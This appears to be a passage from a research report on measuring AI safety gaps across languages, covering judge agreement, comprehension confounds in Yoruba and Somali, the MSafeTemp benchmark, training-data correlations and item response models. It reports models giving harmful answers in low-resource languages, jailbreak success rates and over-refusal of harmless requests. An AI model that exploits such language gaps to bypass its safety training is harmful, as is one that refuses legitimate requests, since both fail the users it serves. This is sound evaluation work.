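Raw agreement between a judge and a person, or between two people, can be misleading when one label is rare. If two annotators each call 10% of answers unsafe, they will agree on 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Observed agreement of 91% would then be a kappa of only 0.5. For the GPT-4o judge in *IndicSafe*, kappa against human labels ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. Between the two human annotators in the Yoruba and Pidgin study it was at least 0.64 for every model and language, with no general drop outside English.

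Very high agreement between annotators needs a closer look. In *AFRIGUARD*, three native speakers per language labelled each request as safe or unsafe, with an average kappa of 0.985. The team had told groups with low agreement to review their labels, without saying which labels were in dispute, so the published figures describe agreement after that review. In Wolof, all three annotators agreed on every request, even when choosing among ten categories of harm, which makes it doubtful that they worked independently. These figures cover only the labels on requests. To check the judge's labels on answers, the team asked reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba whether they agreed with each label, and they did in 87% to 96% of cases. Agreeing with a label is easier than choosing one unprompted, and the other seven languages had no such check.

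Dahir agreed with his judge, a Claude Sonnet model, on all 74 answers he compared. But he had translated the requests himself, he could see the judge's labels, and only six of the 74 answers complied with a harmful request. He calls the result a consistency check, and it gives little evidence about how well the judge recognises harmful answers in Somali.

### Models that don't understand the request

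The Yoruba and Pidgin study shows how badly a measured safety gap between languages can be distorted when models don't understand the requests. Anyanwu and colleagues put their 400 requests to six models, and native speakers scored the answers for harm, helpfulness and whether the model had understood. The published rates come from a 30% sample, or 120 answers per model in each language.

On requests for harmful instructions, the models refused 52% in English and only 12% in Yoruba, but unsafe answers also fell, from 27% to 12%. The models often hadn't understood the Yoruba requests, so neither drop shows whether they were more or less safe in that language. Annotators saw signs of understanding in 38% of the Yoruba answers, compared with 69% in English. In Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, refusals and unsafe answers stayed at 52% and 27%.

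The results for all four types of harm together show how much the models differ:

| Model | Refused, English → Yoruba | Unsafe, English → Yoruba | Understood in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47% → 1% | 18% → 41% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% → 0% | 16% → 31% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% → 55% | 13% → 6% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% → 1% | 13% → 1% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% → 0% | 34% → 11% | 8% |
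| Aya 101 | 5% → 0% | 60% → 25% | 28% |

Aya 101's safety gap of −35 points makes it look far safer in Yoruba than in English, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests, compared with 68% of the English ones. If all its unsafe answers were to requests it understood, it answered nearly the same share of those unsafely in English (60/68, or 88%) and Yoruba (25/28, or 89%).

This correction works for Aya 101 because it refused almost nothing. For other models, refusals interfere with it. GPT-4o mini's English refusals and unsafe answers add up to 65%, yet annotators counted only 50% of its English answers as showing understanding, probably because they marked some bare refusals as showing none. Testing comprehension separately, on harmless requests, is better.

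Across the six models, those that refused more gave fewer unsafe answers in English (correlation −0.84) and Pidgin (−0.97), so refusal counts are a reasonable stand-in for safety in those languages. In Yoruba the correlation was only −0.41. Six models are too few to estimate it precisely (a 95% interval runs from about −0.92 to 0.60), but the table shows more directly that refusal counts are a poor stand-in for safety in Yoruba. Five of the six models refused at most 1% of Yoruba requests, yet their unsafe-answer rates ranged from 1% to 41%. Refusals collapsed by similar amounts in GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 32B, but unsafe answers rose by 23 points in the first and fell by 12 in the second, a difference that a study counting only refusals would have missed.

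Models tend to understand least in the languages where they had the least training text. When a model doesn't understand a prompt, it is less likely to refuse and also less likely to give an unsafe answer. Studies that measure refusals will therefore tend to exaggerate the link between scarce text and weak safety, while studies that measure unsafe answers will tend to hide it. Poor comprehension of other languages can even make English look like the least safe language, so interpreting a reversal like the one Zhang and colleagues found in Grok requires checking that the model understood the other languages.

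Dahir's results in Somali show the same conflict between measures. He gave four small open models 100 harmful requests in each language, along with an English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". His judge labelled each answer as refused, complied or unclear. He reports the gap in refusals, and the safety gap follows from his counts of answers that complied:

| Model | Refused, English → Somali | Refusal gap (points) | Complied, English → Somali | Safety gap (points) | Unclear in Somali |
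|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% → 7% | 93 | 0% → 12% | 12 | 81% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% → 5% | 78 | 17% → 4% | −13 | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% → 25% | 71 | 4% → 4% | 0 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% → 60% | 40 | 0% → 10% | 10 | 30% |

Every refusal gap is large and far beyond chance, but only two of the four models gave more harmful answers in Somali than in English. Gemma has the smallest refusal gap but nearly the largest safety gap. Dahir read the 30 Somali answers that had complied and found only nine coherent passages in Somali. All of these fluent harmful answers came from Gemma, which was the best model at Somali and refused most often. This fits the mismatch account, which holds that a model becomes dangerous in a language once it is good enough at that language to be useful.

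Researchers also disagree about how to score gibberish. Studies that report only the rate of unsafe answers count it as harmless. Azime and colleagues call it "incidental non-assistance" and told their judge not to count it as safe behaviour. On their scale, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32 out of 100 for safety in the African languages and 76 in English, while its scores for language quality were 8 and 74. The same answers could make a model look safer in another language than in English under one scoring method and much less safe under the other. Reporting unclear answers as a separate category avoids this problem.

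### Harmless requests

A set of harmless requests in each language measures over-refusal and shows whether the model can hold a conversation in that language at all.

Dahir added 50 harmless Somali requests after seeing his main results. Gemma's answers were on topic 62% of the time, Aya's 22%, Llama's 6% and Qwen's 0%. Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones. Part of that difference may be due to different labellers, since Dahir labelled the harmless set himself, but there is no sign that Aya refused Somali requests because they were harmful.

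The same model can refuse harmless requests at very different rates in different languages. In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's *IndicSafe*, Mistral 7B refused 62% of harmless requests in Punjabi, 30% in Bengali and 24% in Odia. Qwen 1.5 refused more in Hindi (34%) than in Bengali (22%), although Hindi has more text online. The study didn't include answers in English, so these rates can't be compared with an English one.

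The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones, since a model that can name a capital city in Yoruba may still not understand a question about fraud. *AFRIGUARD* matches the two kinds closely, as Neuwinger and colleagues do, and generates two harmful and two harmless requests for each local scenario. One scenario concerns fake refugee charities in the Congolese city of Goma. A harmless request asks how to register a charity there, and a harmful one asks for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. A model that answers the first sensibly and refuses the second has understood the language and recognized the harmful request.

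### Signs that a measured gap is an artefact

Any of these is a reason to distrust a gap, or at least its size:

- The gap shrinks sharply or changes sign when the evaluator counts unsafe answers instead of refusals.
- Refusals and unsafe answers together make up much less than 100% of answers to clearly harmful requests, and nobody has reported what the rest were.
- The model's answers to harmless requests in the language are mostly off topic or in another language.
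- The model refuses harmless requests about as often as harmful ones.
- Native speakers disagree with the judge more often in that language than in English, or have not checked its labels there.
- The judge failed to label more answers in one language than in the other, and the evaluator left them out.
- The gap disappears when a native speaker removes requests whose translations are milder or unclear.
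- The confidence interval for the gap includes zero, or the order of the languages changes when the evaluator repeats the test.
- Answers hit the length limit more often in one language. Dahir's limit of 512 tokens allows roughly 470 words in English but only 205 to 235 in Somali, so a Somali answer may stop before the harmful part.
- The English requests come from a well-known public test. Developers may have trained the model to refuse those very requests in English, in which case the gap should shrink on newly written ones.

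## A test on models whose training data are public

For Apertus and Olmo, an evaluator can find out both what the model was trained on and how often it fails in each language. The failure rates come from MSafeTemp, a multilingual test that Neuwinger and colleagues released in October 2026. They ran it on eight open models, including three versions of Apertus and one Olmo 3 model, Olmo-3.1-32B.

### How MSafeTemp works

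The test starts from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public English benchmark. Well-aligned models often refuse to translate such requests, so the team used templates. Google's Gemma 4, a language model, replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled slots, translates the harmless remainder, and fills the slots directly in the target language. A second model checks the results. For example, one English request asks for a message urging students to bully a classmate. In one German version, the message urges local football fans to harass a referee.

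Each request has three wordings per language and up to five sets of fillings per wording. This gives about 2,900 prompts per language, or about 174,000 per model across 60 languages. To measure over-refusal, the team filled the same templates with harmless words, producing nearly 30,000 control requests. A smaller set of harmful requests names real local groups, institutions and events.

The 2,900 prompts in each language all derive from the same 200 requests, so they provide less information than 2,900 independent prompts would. To account for this, the team resampled all the prompts derived from a request as a group. Olmo's average rate outside English was 13.7%, with an interval of 12.2% to 15.2%. Intervals for single languages should usually be wider.

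The requests are also less closely matched across languages than direct translations would be, because the model chose the fillings separately in each language. Polish and Zulu versions of a request share a template but may name different crimes. The fillings matter a great deal because templates that drew unsafe answers with some fillings and safe answers with others accounted for at least 83% of each model's unsafe answers. If the fillings were milder in one language, the model would look safer in that language.

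One judge model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, labelled all the answers. The team had two other judges relabel a sample of answers to harmful requests from six versions of Apertus and Llama. Their agreement with the main judge was only moderate (kappa 0.40 and 0.46), mostly because the main judge was stricter about partly compliant answers. Agreement was also lower outside English, and for one of the two judges kappa fell from 0.53 in English to 0.31 in low-resource languages. Both usually agreed with the main judge on whether translation made a model less safe, but that is a weaker check than agreeing on the ranking of 60 languages.

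People who knew the languages checked some of the requests in 11 languages, none of them African, but nobody did the same for the answers.

### English against translated requests

These are the average unsafe-answer rates for seven of the models, with over-refusal on the harmless controls:

| Model | English | Translated | Safety gap (points) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 | 4.6% |
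| Apertus-70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | 7.7 | 5.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 3.3 | 10.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.6 | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1 | 3.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0% | 4.2% | −1.8 | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | −2.7 | 7.7% |

Olmo is nearly perfectly safe in English but the least safe of the seven models in other languages, so testing only in English would have badly misled an evaluator. Llama is less safe in English than it is on average in the other languages. Qwen has almost no gap between English and the other languages, and this isn't because it refuses everything.

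The English column uses prompts built from the same templates as the translations, which makes it the fairest baseline. Some models have higher English rates with the original HarmBench wording. For example, Apertus-70B's English rate is 8.5% with that wording, which shrinks its gap to 4.5 points.

### Unsafe answers beside training text

Neuwinger and colleagues did not compare their results with the models' training data, so the rankings and correlations from here on are this report's own calculations. They cover the 13 non-English languages for which the earlier section on language composition gives a share of FineWeb-2, the public web corpus that supplied Apertus's non-English web text. The tiers come from Deng and colleagues, who based them on each language's share of Common Crawl.

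| Language | Share of FineWeb-2 documents | Web tier | Apertus-8B | Apertus-70B | Apertus-v1.5-8B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 13.3% | high | 8.9% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Chinese | 12.7% | high | 8.4% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Italian | 4.8% | high | 9.0% | 11.1% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 1.27% | medium | 17.3% | 16.0% | 0.4% | 15.4% |
| Arabic | 1.26% | medium | 9.6% | 9.1% | 0.8% | 13.9% |
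| Vietnamese | 0.89% | high | 5.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 9.1% |
| Thai | 0.79% | medium | 11.1% | 13.1% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| Hindi | 0.45% | medium | 7.3% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 18.5% |
| Bengali | 0.31% | low | 9.2% | 18.2% | 3.4% | 25.1% |
| Swahili | 0.024% | low | 17.8% | 15.6% | 8.4% | about 29% |
| Amharic | 0.009% | low | 4.9% | 9.0% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| Yoruba | smaller | low | 9.6% | 10.9% | 15.5% | 16.8% |
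| Zulu | smaller | low | 7.7% | 7.1% | 9.0% | 15.2% |

(The Swahili figure for Olmo comes from working back from the study's averages.)

The shares are not equally reliable for the three Apertus models and Olmo. Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept FineWeb-2's proportions, so the order of languages should be right for the original Apertus models. For version 1.5, that order applies only to the first 15 trillion tokens, which were followed by another round of pretraining. Olmo's English-only mix gives no order, so an evaluator can at best assume that the non-English text that got past the filters has roughly the web's proportions.

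Here is the ordering test for Apertus-70B, the larger of the two original models. Yoruba and Zulu tie for the last two places in the ranking by text, so each gets a rank of 12.5.

| Language | Rank by share | Safety gap (points) | Rank by gap | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 1 | 2.9 | 12 | 121 |
| Chinese | 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 49 |
| Italian | 3 | 5.8 | 6 | 9 |
| Korean | 4 | 10.7 | 2 | 4 |
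| Arabic | 5 | 3.8 | 10 | 25 |
| Vietnamese | 6 | 9.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Thai | 7 | 7.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Hindi | 8 | 5.0 | 8 | 0 |
| Bengali | 9 | 12.9 | 1 | 64 |
| Swahili | 10 | 10.3 | 3 | 49 |
| Amharic | 11 | 3.7 | 11 | 0 |
| Yoruba | 12.5 | 5.6 | 7 | 30.25 |
| Zulu | 12.5 | 1.8 | 13 | 0.25 |

The squared rank differences add up to 359.5, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 359.5)/(13 × 168) = 0.01. That is almost no correlation, whereas the claim predicts a clearly negative one.

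The next table repeats the calculation for the other models, with a correction for ties. It includes Llama-3.3-70B for comparison, although Meta has not disclosed how much of Llama's training text was in each language. The last two columns use a second set of requests from the same study. These 500 requests were originally written in English and appear in 44 languages, including all of the 13 except Zulu. Nearly all are worded as attempts to trick the model.

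| Model | FineWeb-2 documents | FineWeb-2 bytes | Web tiers | Second set, documents | Second set, web tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Apertus-70B | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | −0.88 | −0.82 | −0.82 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.62 | −0.68 | −0.71 | −0.24 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.61 | −0.75 | −0.79 | 0.19 | −0.04 |

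With 13 languages, chance produces a correlation stronger than about ±0.55 one time in twenty. By that standard, version 1.5, Olmo and Llama pass the ordering test on the HarmBench requests. Of these, only version 1.5 also passes on the second set.

The prediction fails outright for the two original Apertus models, whose language composition outsiders know best. This is partly due to noise. In Apertus-8B, eight of the 13 languages have rates between 7.3% and 9.6%, too close together for their order to mean much. With so few languages, the test could also easily miss a real correlation of −0.4.

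But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the two original models trained on almost the same text and still differ a lot. Apertus-70B gave unsafe answers about twice as often as Apertus-8B in Bengali and more than twice as often in Vietnamese and Hungarian. The two models' rankings of the 13 languages correlate at 0.53. If the pretraining mix largely fixed the order, the correlation should be much closer to 1.

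### Whether disclosure added anything

On this evidence, sorting the languages into three tiers by their share of the web predicts the gaps about as well as using their estimated shares of the training text. The tiers do slightly better for Olmo and Llama, and the estimated shares do slightly better for version 1.5. With only 13 languages, none of these differences is large enough to rely on.

This is partly because of which models are open. Apertus follows the web's proportions and Olmo's disclosed mix can't be used to rank the languages, so neither allows a fair test of added value. Such a test would require a model whose developer departed from the web's proportions, disclosed the amount of each language, and let outsiders measure safety in the languages affected.

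Olmo's rate of unsafe responses ranged from 2.4% in French to about 29% in Swahili. Its disclosure could have misled an evaluator into expecting the model to be equally unsafe in every language except English, or too poor at those languages to be dangerous.

### Refusals follow the training text more closely

The results for the harmless controls are different. A model that refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one has at least learned to refuse in that language. Across the same 13 languages, a language's share of FineWeb-2 documents correlates with the model's over-refusal rate at 0.69 for Apertus-8B, 0.79 for Apertus-70B, 0.89 for Olmo and 0.96 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Apertus-v1.5-8B refused 41% of the harmless requests in Chinese, 14% in Bengali, 3% in Yoruba and under 1% in Zulu.

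The amount of text in a language predicted how readily these models refused in it well, but predicted how often they gave unsafe answers much less reliably. The web tiers again do about as well, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.94. The likely reason for the difference, based on the Yoruba study, is that a poor command of the language reduces both refusals and harmful answers.

Human raters doubted the "harmless" labels on many of the control requests. These doubts matter little for measuring how readily a model refuses, as long as the borderline requests are spread evenly across languages.

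### Why Zulu can look safer than Polish

Some individual results are hard to explain if scarce text causes weak safety. Apertus-70B gave unsafe answers to 7.1% of requests in Zulu and 19.5% in Polish, although Polish is one of the larger languages on the web. Olmo's unsafe-answer rate was 7.8% in Amharic and 24.4% in Greek.

The mismatch account from 2023 offers an explanation: failures should peak in languages that a model understands but that its safety training has not reached. Write C for the share of requests in a language that the model understands and can answer coherently, and H for the share of those that it answers unsafely. If garbled answers count as harmless, the unsafe-answer rate is

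U = C × H.

As training text gets scarcer, C falls and H rises. In an invented example, a language with plenty of text has C = 0.98 and H = 0.05, so about 5% of answers are unsafe. A language with a moderate amount has C = 0.8 and H = 0.25, which gives 20%, and one with very little has C = 0.15 and H = 0.4, which gives 6%. The first and last languages get almost the same score, the first because H is low and the last because C is low.

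A rank correlation can't detect a peak like this, since the rise and the fall cancel out. A simple alternative is to average the rates over the three languages with the most text (Russian, Chinese and Italian), the six in the middle (Korean to Bengali) and the four with the least. The table adds Olmo-3-7B, a smaller relative of Olmo-3.1-32B, which the team tested in a later run.

| Model | Three largest | Middle six | Four smallest |
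|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 14.3% | 30.5% | 14.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 4.7% | 15.7% | 17.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 9.7% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.5% | 1.2% | 9.2% |

Olmo-3-7B has the predicted peak. Its rates are highest in Korean (38.6%), Thai (35.9%) and Arabic (34.6%) and lowest in Amharic (5.8%), yet the rank correlation between a language's rate and its number of FineWeb-2 documents is only 0.11. The larger Olmo's rates are highest in Bengali and Swahili, which have less text. This makes sense if a larger model can handle languages that a smaller one trained on similar data cannot. Apertus-70B has a lower, less certain peak.

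Olmo-3-7B's Amharic results after further training also fit. In the study's experiments, training the model on safety data in many languages made it safer in nearly all of them, but its unsafe-answer rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. One plausible explanation is that the model had been too poor at Amharic to give harmful answers, and the extra training improved its Amharic more than its safety.

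### What happens when garbled answers are left out

If poor comprehension hides failures in the smallest languages, removing garbled answers should raise the measured rate of unsafe answers there. In the main run, the team scored every reply, including endless repetitions and copies of the prompt. A later run of Apertus-8B appears to have counted only usable replies. The unsafe-answer rate hardly changed in Russian or Italian, but it rose from 4.9% to 31.8% in Amharic, from 9.6% to 26.7% in Yoruba and from 7.7% to 12.4% in Zulu. Polish stayed at about 11%, so Zulu moved from below Polish to above it.

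The average for the four smallest languages rose from 10% to 21%, while the averages for the other two groups barely changed. The rank correlation with FineWeb-2 documents went from 0.05 to −0.50, and with bytes from −0.06 to −0.63. For this model, whether scarce text predicts weak safety depends largely on how the evaluator scores nonsense.

The 4.9% rate estimates how often a harmful request in Amharic gets a harmful answer, while the 31.8% rate estimates how often a coherent Amharic answer is harmful. If every unsafe Amharic answer in the first run was also usable, only about 15% of Amharic replies were usable (4.9/31.8). Those replies are a small and unrepresentative part of the model's output, so the 31.8% rate does not measure the danger an Amharic speaker faces.

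Other results fit less well. In Swahili the rate fell from 17.8% to 13.9%. Dropping harmless gibberish can't lower the rate, so either the first run counted some degenerate replies as unsafe or the runs differed in another way. Neuwinger and colleagues also excluded degenerate replies from the second set of requests, and Apertus-8B still shows no sign of higher rates there in languages with less text. Many of those requests are long role-playing prompts, so they may require stronger language skills.

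Repetition can't explain Olmo's low Amharic rate either. On the second set, the team discarded fewer than 1% of Olmo-3.1-32B's replies, and the model's rate was 3.9% in Amharic and 15.7% in Greek. Some of the Amharic replies may have looked fluent but been irrelevant, which the filter wouldn't catch. MSafeTemp's main measure doesn't separate such replies from refusals, unlike the scoring Azime and colleagues used. A published refusal rate on the harmful Amharic requests would help distinguish the two, since Olmo refused only 0.8% of the harmless ones.

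### Problems for the peak hypothesis

The location of the peaks is harder to explain. Apertus-70B's highest rates are in Hungarian (24.0%), Croatian (21.5%), Bulgarian (19.9%), Serbian (19.7%) and Polish (19.5%), while Olmo-3.1-32B's are in Swahili, Albanian, Bengali, Greek and Urdu. This is closer to the opposite of what we would expect if models were least safe in languages with a certain intermediate amount of training text. Apertus-70B trained on trillions of tokens outside English, while Olmo had only the non-English text that its filters missed. Olmo should therefore be at its worst in larger languages than Apertus, since only those would have left it enough text to learn from.

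Garbled answers may hide some of Apertus-70B's failures in smaller languages. The team notes that the model repeated itself endlessly on most Amharic prompts in the second set. Even with those replies removed, its failure rates in Bulgarian, Polish and Hungarian stayed near 19% to 21%, above Swahili's 17%. Something other than the amount of pretraining text must be contributing, and an obvious candidate is what each model's later training covered.

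Having a large, closely related language may also matter. Olmo's rate was 4.8% in Galician, a small language close to Spanish (2.5%) and Portuguese (4.0%), but 25.8% in Albanian, which has no close relative of that size. Safe behaviour may transfer between related languages along with vocabulary and grammar, in which case the model would handle Galician much better than the language's share of the training text suggests.

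The peak hypothesis therefore explains some results well but does not yet give a rule for predicting them. Any failed prediction would be easy to explain away by deciding afterwards that the model understood a language better or worse than expected. A proper test would first measure comprehension with harmless questions in each language, then check whether unsafe answers are most common where comprehension is decent and refusals are rare.

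### Apertus before and after version 1.5

Comparing the two versions of Apertus-8B seems closer to an experiment. The average unsafe-answer rate outside English fell from 10.1% in the original model to 1.9% in version 1.5. Over-refusal rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, so part of the improvement came from refusing more often, including when requests were harmless.

The improvement was also uneven. The rate fell in 56 of the 59 languages other than English, but it rose from 9.6% to 15.5% in Yoruba, from 7.7% to 9.0% in Zulu and from 10.1% to 11.1% in Hausa. Version 1.5 refused almost no harmless requests in these three languages. On the smaller set of harmful requests that name local groups and events, the new model gave unsafe answers to 1.8% on average, but to 39% in Hausa and 21% in Yoruba.

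Despite the increases, version 1.5 may be no less inclined to refuse in those languages. Among the usable replies in the later run, the original model's rate in Yoruba was 26.7%, compared with 15.5% for version 1.5. Version 1.5 may produce less nonsense in Yoruba, which would make it more dangerous to a Yoruba speaker in practice even if its safety training had improved.

The difference between the versions also explains the oddest pair of results in the correlation table. The amount of training text in a language does not correlate with safety in the original Apertus-8B, but it correlates very strongly in its successor. This is probably because the new model became very safe in languages with plenty of training text, which left the low-resource languages as outliers. Better safety training can therefore make language composition a better predictor.

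The change may not be due to safety training alone, because pretraining changed as well. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the developers' description of the model, says that version 1.5 continues the original's pretraining with a mix that includes images and audio. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* puts the addition at 4 trillion tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B. Slides from SAMS (2026) mention extra high-quality data on health, education and justice.

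The overall balance between English and other languages may not have changed much. LM Studio's *apertus v1.5*, a third-party page for the model, lists 60% English and 40% other languages, about the same as in the original. That split doesn't show whether Yoruba or Zulu gained or lost text, and 4 trillion tokens is more than enough to change what a model can do in a small language.

Neuwinger and colleagues found that after pretraining alone, the version 1.5 base model gave unsafe answers to only 2.3% of the non-English HarmBench requests and refused 34% of the harmless controls. The original base model gave unsafe answers to 14.2% of the requests and refused under 2% of the controls. These figures are rough because many of the base models' replies were unusable, but most of the improvement seems to have been in place before the usual safety training began. The added pretraining data may have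 contained examples of an assistant refusing requests, in which case some of this model's safety training took place during pretraining.

The comparison therefore doesn't meet the standard for the intervention test. The developers changed the amount of text, its content and the later training all at once, so nobody can tell from the results how much each contributed. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) also presents the new version as a reasoning model, which is another possible cause.

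Version 1.5 still gave unsafe answers to 24.6% of the harmful requests when the team placed them inside jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a model's safety training. The original version did so for 31.8%.

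## Capability, developer and resource tier as rival predictors

Few developers disclose enough about language composition to test it as a predictor, and the results for Apertus and Olmo come from a handful of models. Predicting gaps in commercial models as well requires replacing composition data with something outsiders can observe, such as how well a model handles a language, who developed the model, or the language's resource tier.

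### A statistical model of unsafe answers

Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers from 16 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They used 315 harmful requests that Deng and colleagues released in ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high-resource); Arabic, Korean and Thai (medium-resource); and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low-resource). They ran most models at four randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total, and sent each request in each language to every configuration ten times. The settings made little difference, so the 61 configurations are closer to 16 independent cases.

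An unsafe-answer rate mixes up how cautious a model is with how difficult the requests are. To separate them, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty from the same exam results. Here the models are the students, and a safe answer counts as a correct one. For configuration j, request i and language L,

P(safe) = σ(α(i) × [θ(j) + δ(j, L) − β(i) − γ(L) − τ(i, L)]).

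The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and large positive numbers approach 100%.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ(j) | How safe the configuration is in general |
| δ(j, L) | How far this configuration's safety in the language departs from its safety in English |
| β(i) | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ(L) | How much harder the language makes every request, for every model |
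| τ(i, L) | Extra difficulty of this request in this language |
| α(i) | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

In an invented example, a request has α = 2.7 and β = 0, and the model has θ = 0.9. In English, where δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, the probability of a safe answer is σ(2.43), or 92%. If δ is −0.2, γ is 0.1 and τ is 0.2 in Swahili, the sum in brackets falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and the probability falls to σ(1.08), or 75%. The model, the language and the way this request comes across in Swahili each contribute to the rise in the chance of an unsafe answer from 8% to 25%.

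The answers alone don't determine the split between γ and τ, because adding 0.1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.1 from τ for every Swahili request would leave all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore chose 40 requests that behaved similarly across languages, held their τ values close to zero, and assumed that most other τ values are small.

A language's resource tier is the same for every model, so it might help predict γ and τ but can't predict δ, the part that varies from one model to another. Disclosed language composition is specific to each model, so it might predict δ.

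### How much depends on the language

Zhang and colleagues test how well each kind of information (language, model and request) predicts whether held-out answers are safe. This is the closest they come to splitting the variation into percentages for each. The scores below are the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen safe answer as safer than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

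| Average safety rate used to predict | Random answers set aside | One developer set aside | One language set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the language | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.500 |
| For the model | 0.701 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| For the model in that language | 0.711 | 0.541 | 0.500 |
| For the request in that language | 0.894 | 0.863 | 0.500 |
| Full statistical model | 0.939 | 0.834 | 0.875 |

Knowing only the language is barely better than guessing. Knowing the model helps more, and adding the language to it raises the score by just 0.01. The requests matter most, since nearly every model refuses some of them while many models answer others. (The researchers didn't test a predictor that used the request without the language, so the 0.894 can't be divided exactly.)

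However, this measure understates differences between languages. If a model answered 5% of requests unsafely in one language and 10% in another, predicting from language alone would score only 0.59, even though the unsafe rate doubles. A score of 0.875 on a held-out language means that the method ranks requests in that language well by risk, but its estimate of the language's overall unsafe-answer rate could still be off by 20 percentage points.

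The spread of the estimates makes language look more important. General safety, θ, has a standard deviation of 0.70 across configurations. The standard deviation of δ, which measures how a particular model's safety changes between languages, is 0.38, about half as large. A model's own language composition would have to explain this variation in δ.

Low-resource languages stand out slightly in the request-level term, τ. After accounting for the general effect of the language, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Those seven include Bengali, even though it is in the lowest resource tier. Language and type of harm together explain only 8.2% of the variation in τ, and some of the rest comes from bad translations. The five largest values all belong to a request about hot-wiring a car, which the Bengali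 translation turned into a question about warming up a car.

### Grok's reversal

Of the 22 configurations that were least safe in English, 16 were versions of xAI's Grok, four were DeepSeek's and two were Claude's. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, so its reversal involves few answers. Grok's reversal is much larger. Its versions without a separate reasoning step gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. For the reasoning versions, the figures were 10.0% and 6.8%.

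Poor comprehension made some models look safe in Yoruba, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether it did the same for Grok. They used GPT-4.1 mini to find responses in which Grok said it couldn't read the language, asked for a translation, or went off topic, then removed those responses and recalculated the rates.

| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | Unsafe | Unsafe after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
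| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The correction changed every rate by less than one percentage point. The audit would have missed a vague answer that stayed on topic, but the researchers also read 300 answers from configurations that were least safe in English. They typically found detailed help in English and a short refusal in the low-resource language, which looks like a real difference in behaviour.

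A shortage of English text can hardly explain why some models are least safe in English. The pattern is not a fixed trait of a developer's models either. On a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but this group included eight fewer Grok configurations than before and eight from OpenAI's GPT family, which had none in the first test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances of helpfulness and safety, but they have no tested explanation.

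### The developer

Models from different developers can behave very differently in the same language. In Albanian, Neuwinger and colleagues measured unsafe-answer rates of 0.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, 4.0% for Llama-3.3-70B, 15.2% for Apertus-70B and 25.8% for Olmo-3.1-32B. The amount of Albanian on the web is the same for all four models, so it can't explain these differences.

Large gaps also occur in languages with plenty of text. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight speech models in five languages and found unsafe-answer rates of 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the others. Open models accounted for most of the difference. Voxtral, from the French company Mistral, gave unsafe answers 28% of the time in Spanish and French, about 15 points above its English rate. An evaluator who sorted languages by resource tier would have put Spanish and French near the bottom of the testing list.

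The developer, as a predictor, combines the effects of everything the developer did, including its choice of pretraining text, the safety examples and any filters, so it can't show which of these matters. It can't be used for a company's first model, and it can mislead even for later ones, as the change between the two versions of Apertus-8B showed.

### Measured capability

An evaluator can also test how well a model works in each language. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) gave six models the 200 HarmBench requests in ten languages. For eight of the languages, they also measured accuracy on MMMLU, a translated set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Across the 48 model-language pairs, accuracy and the unsafe-answer rate had a rank correlation of −0.70.

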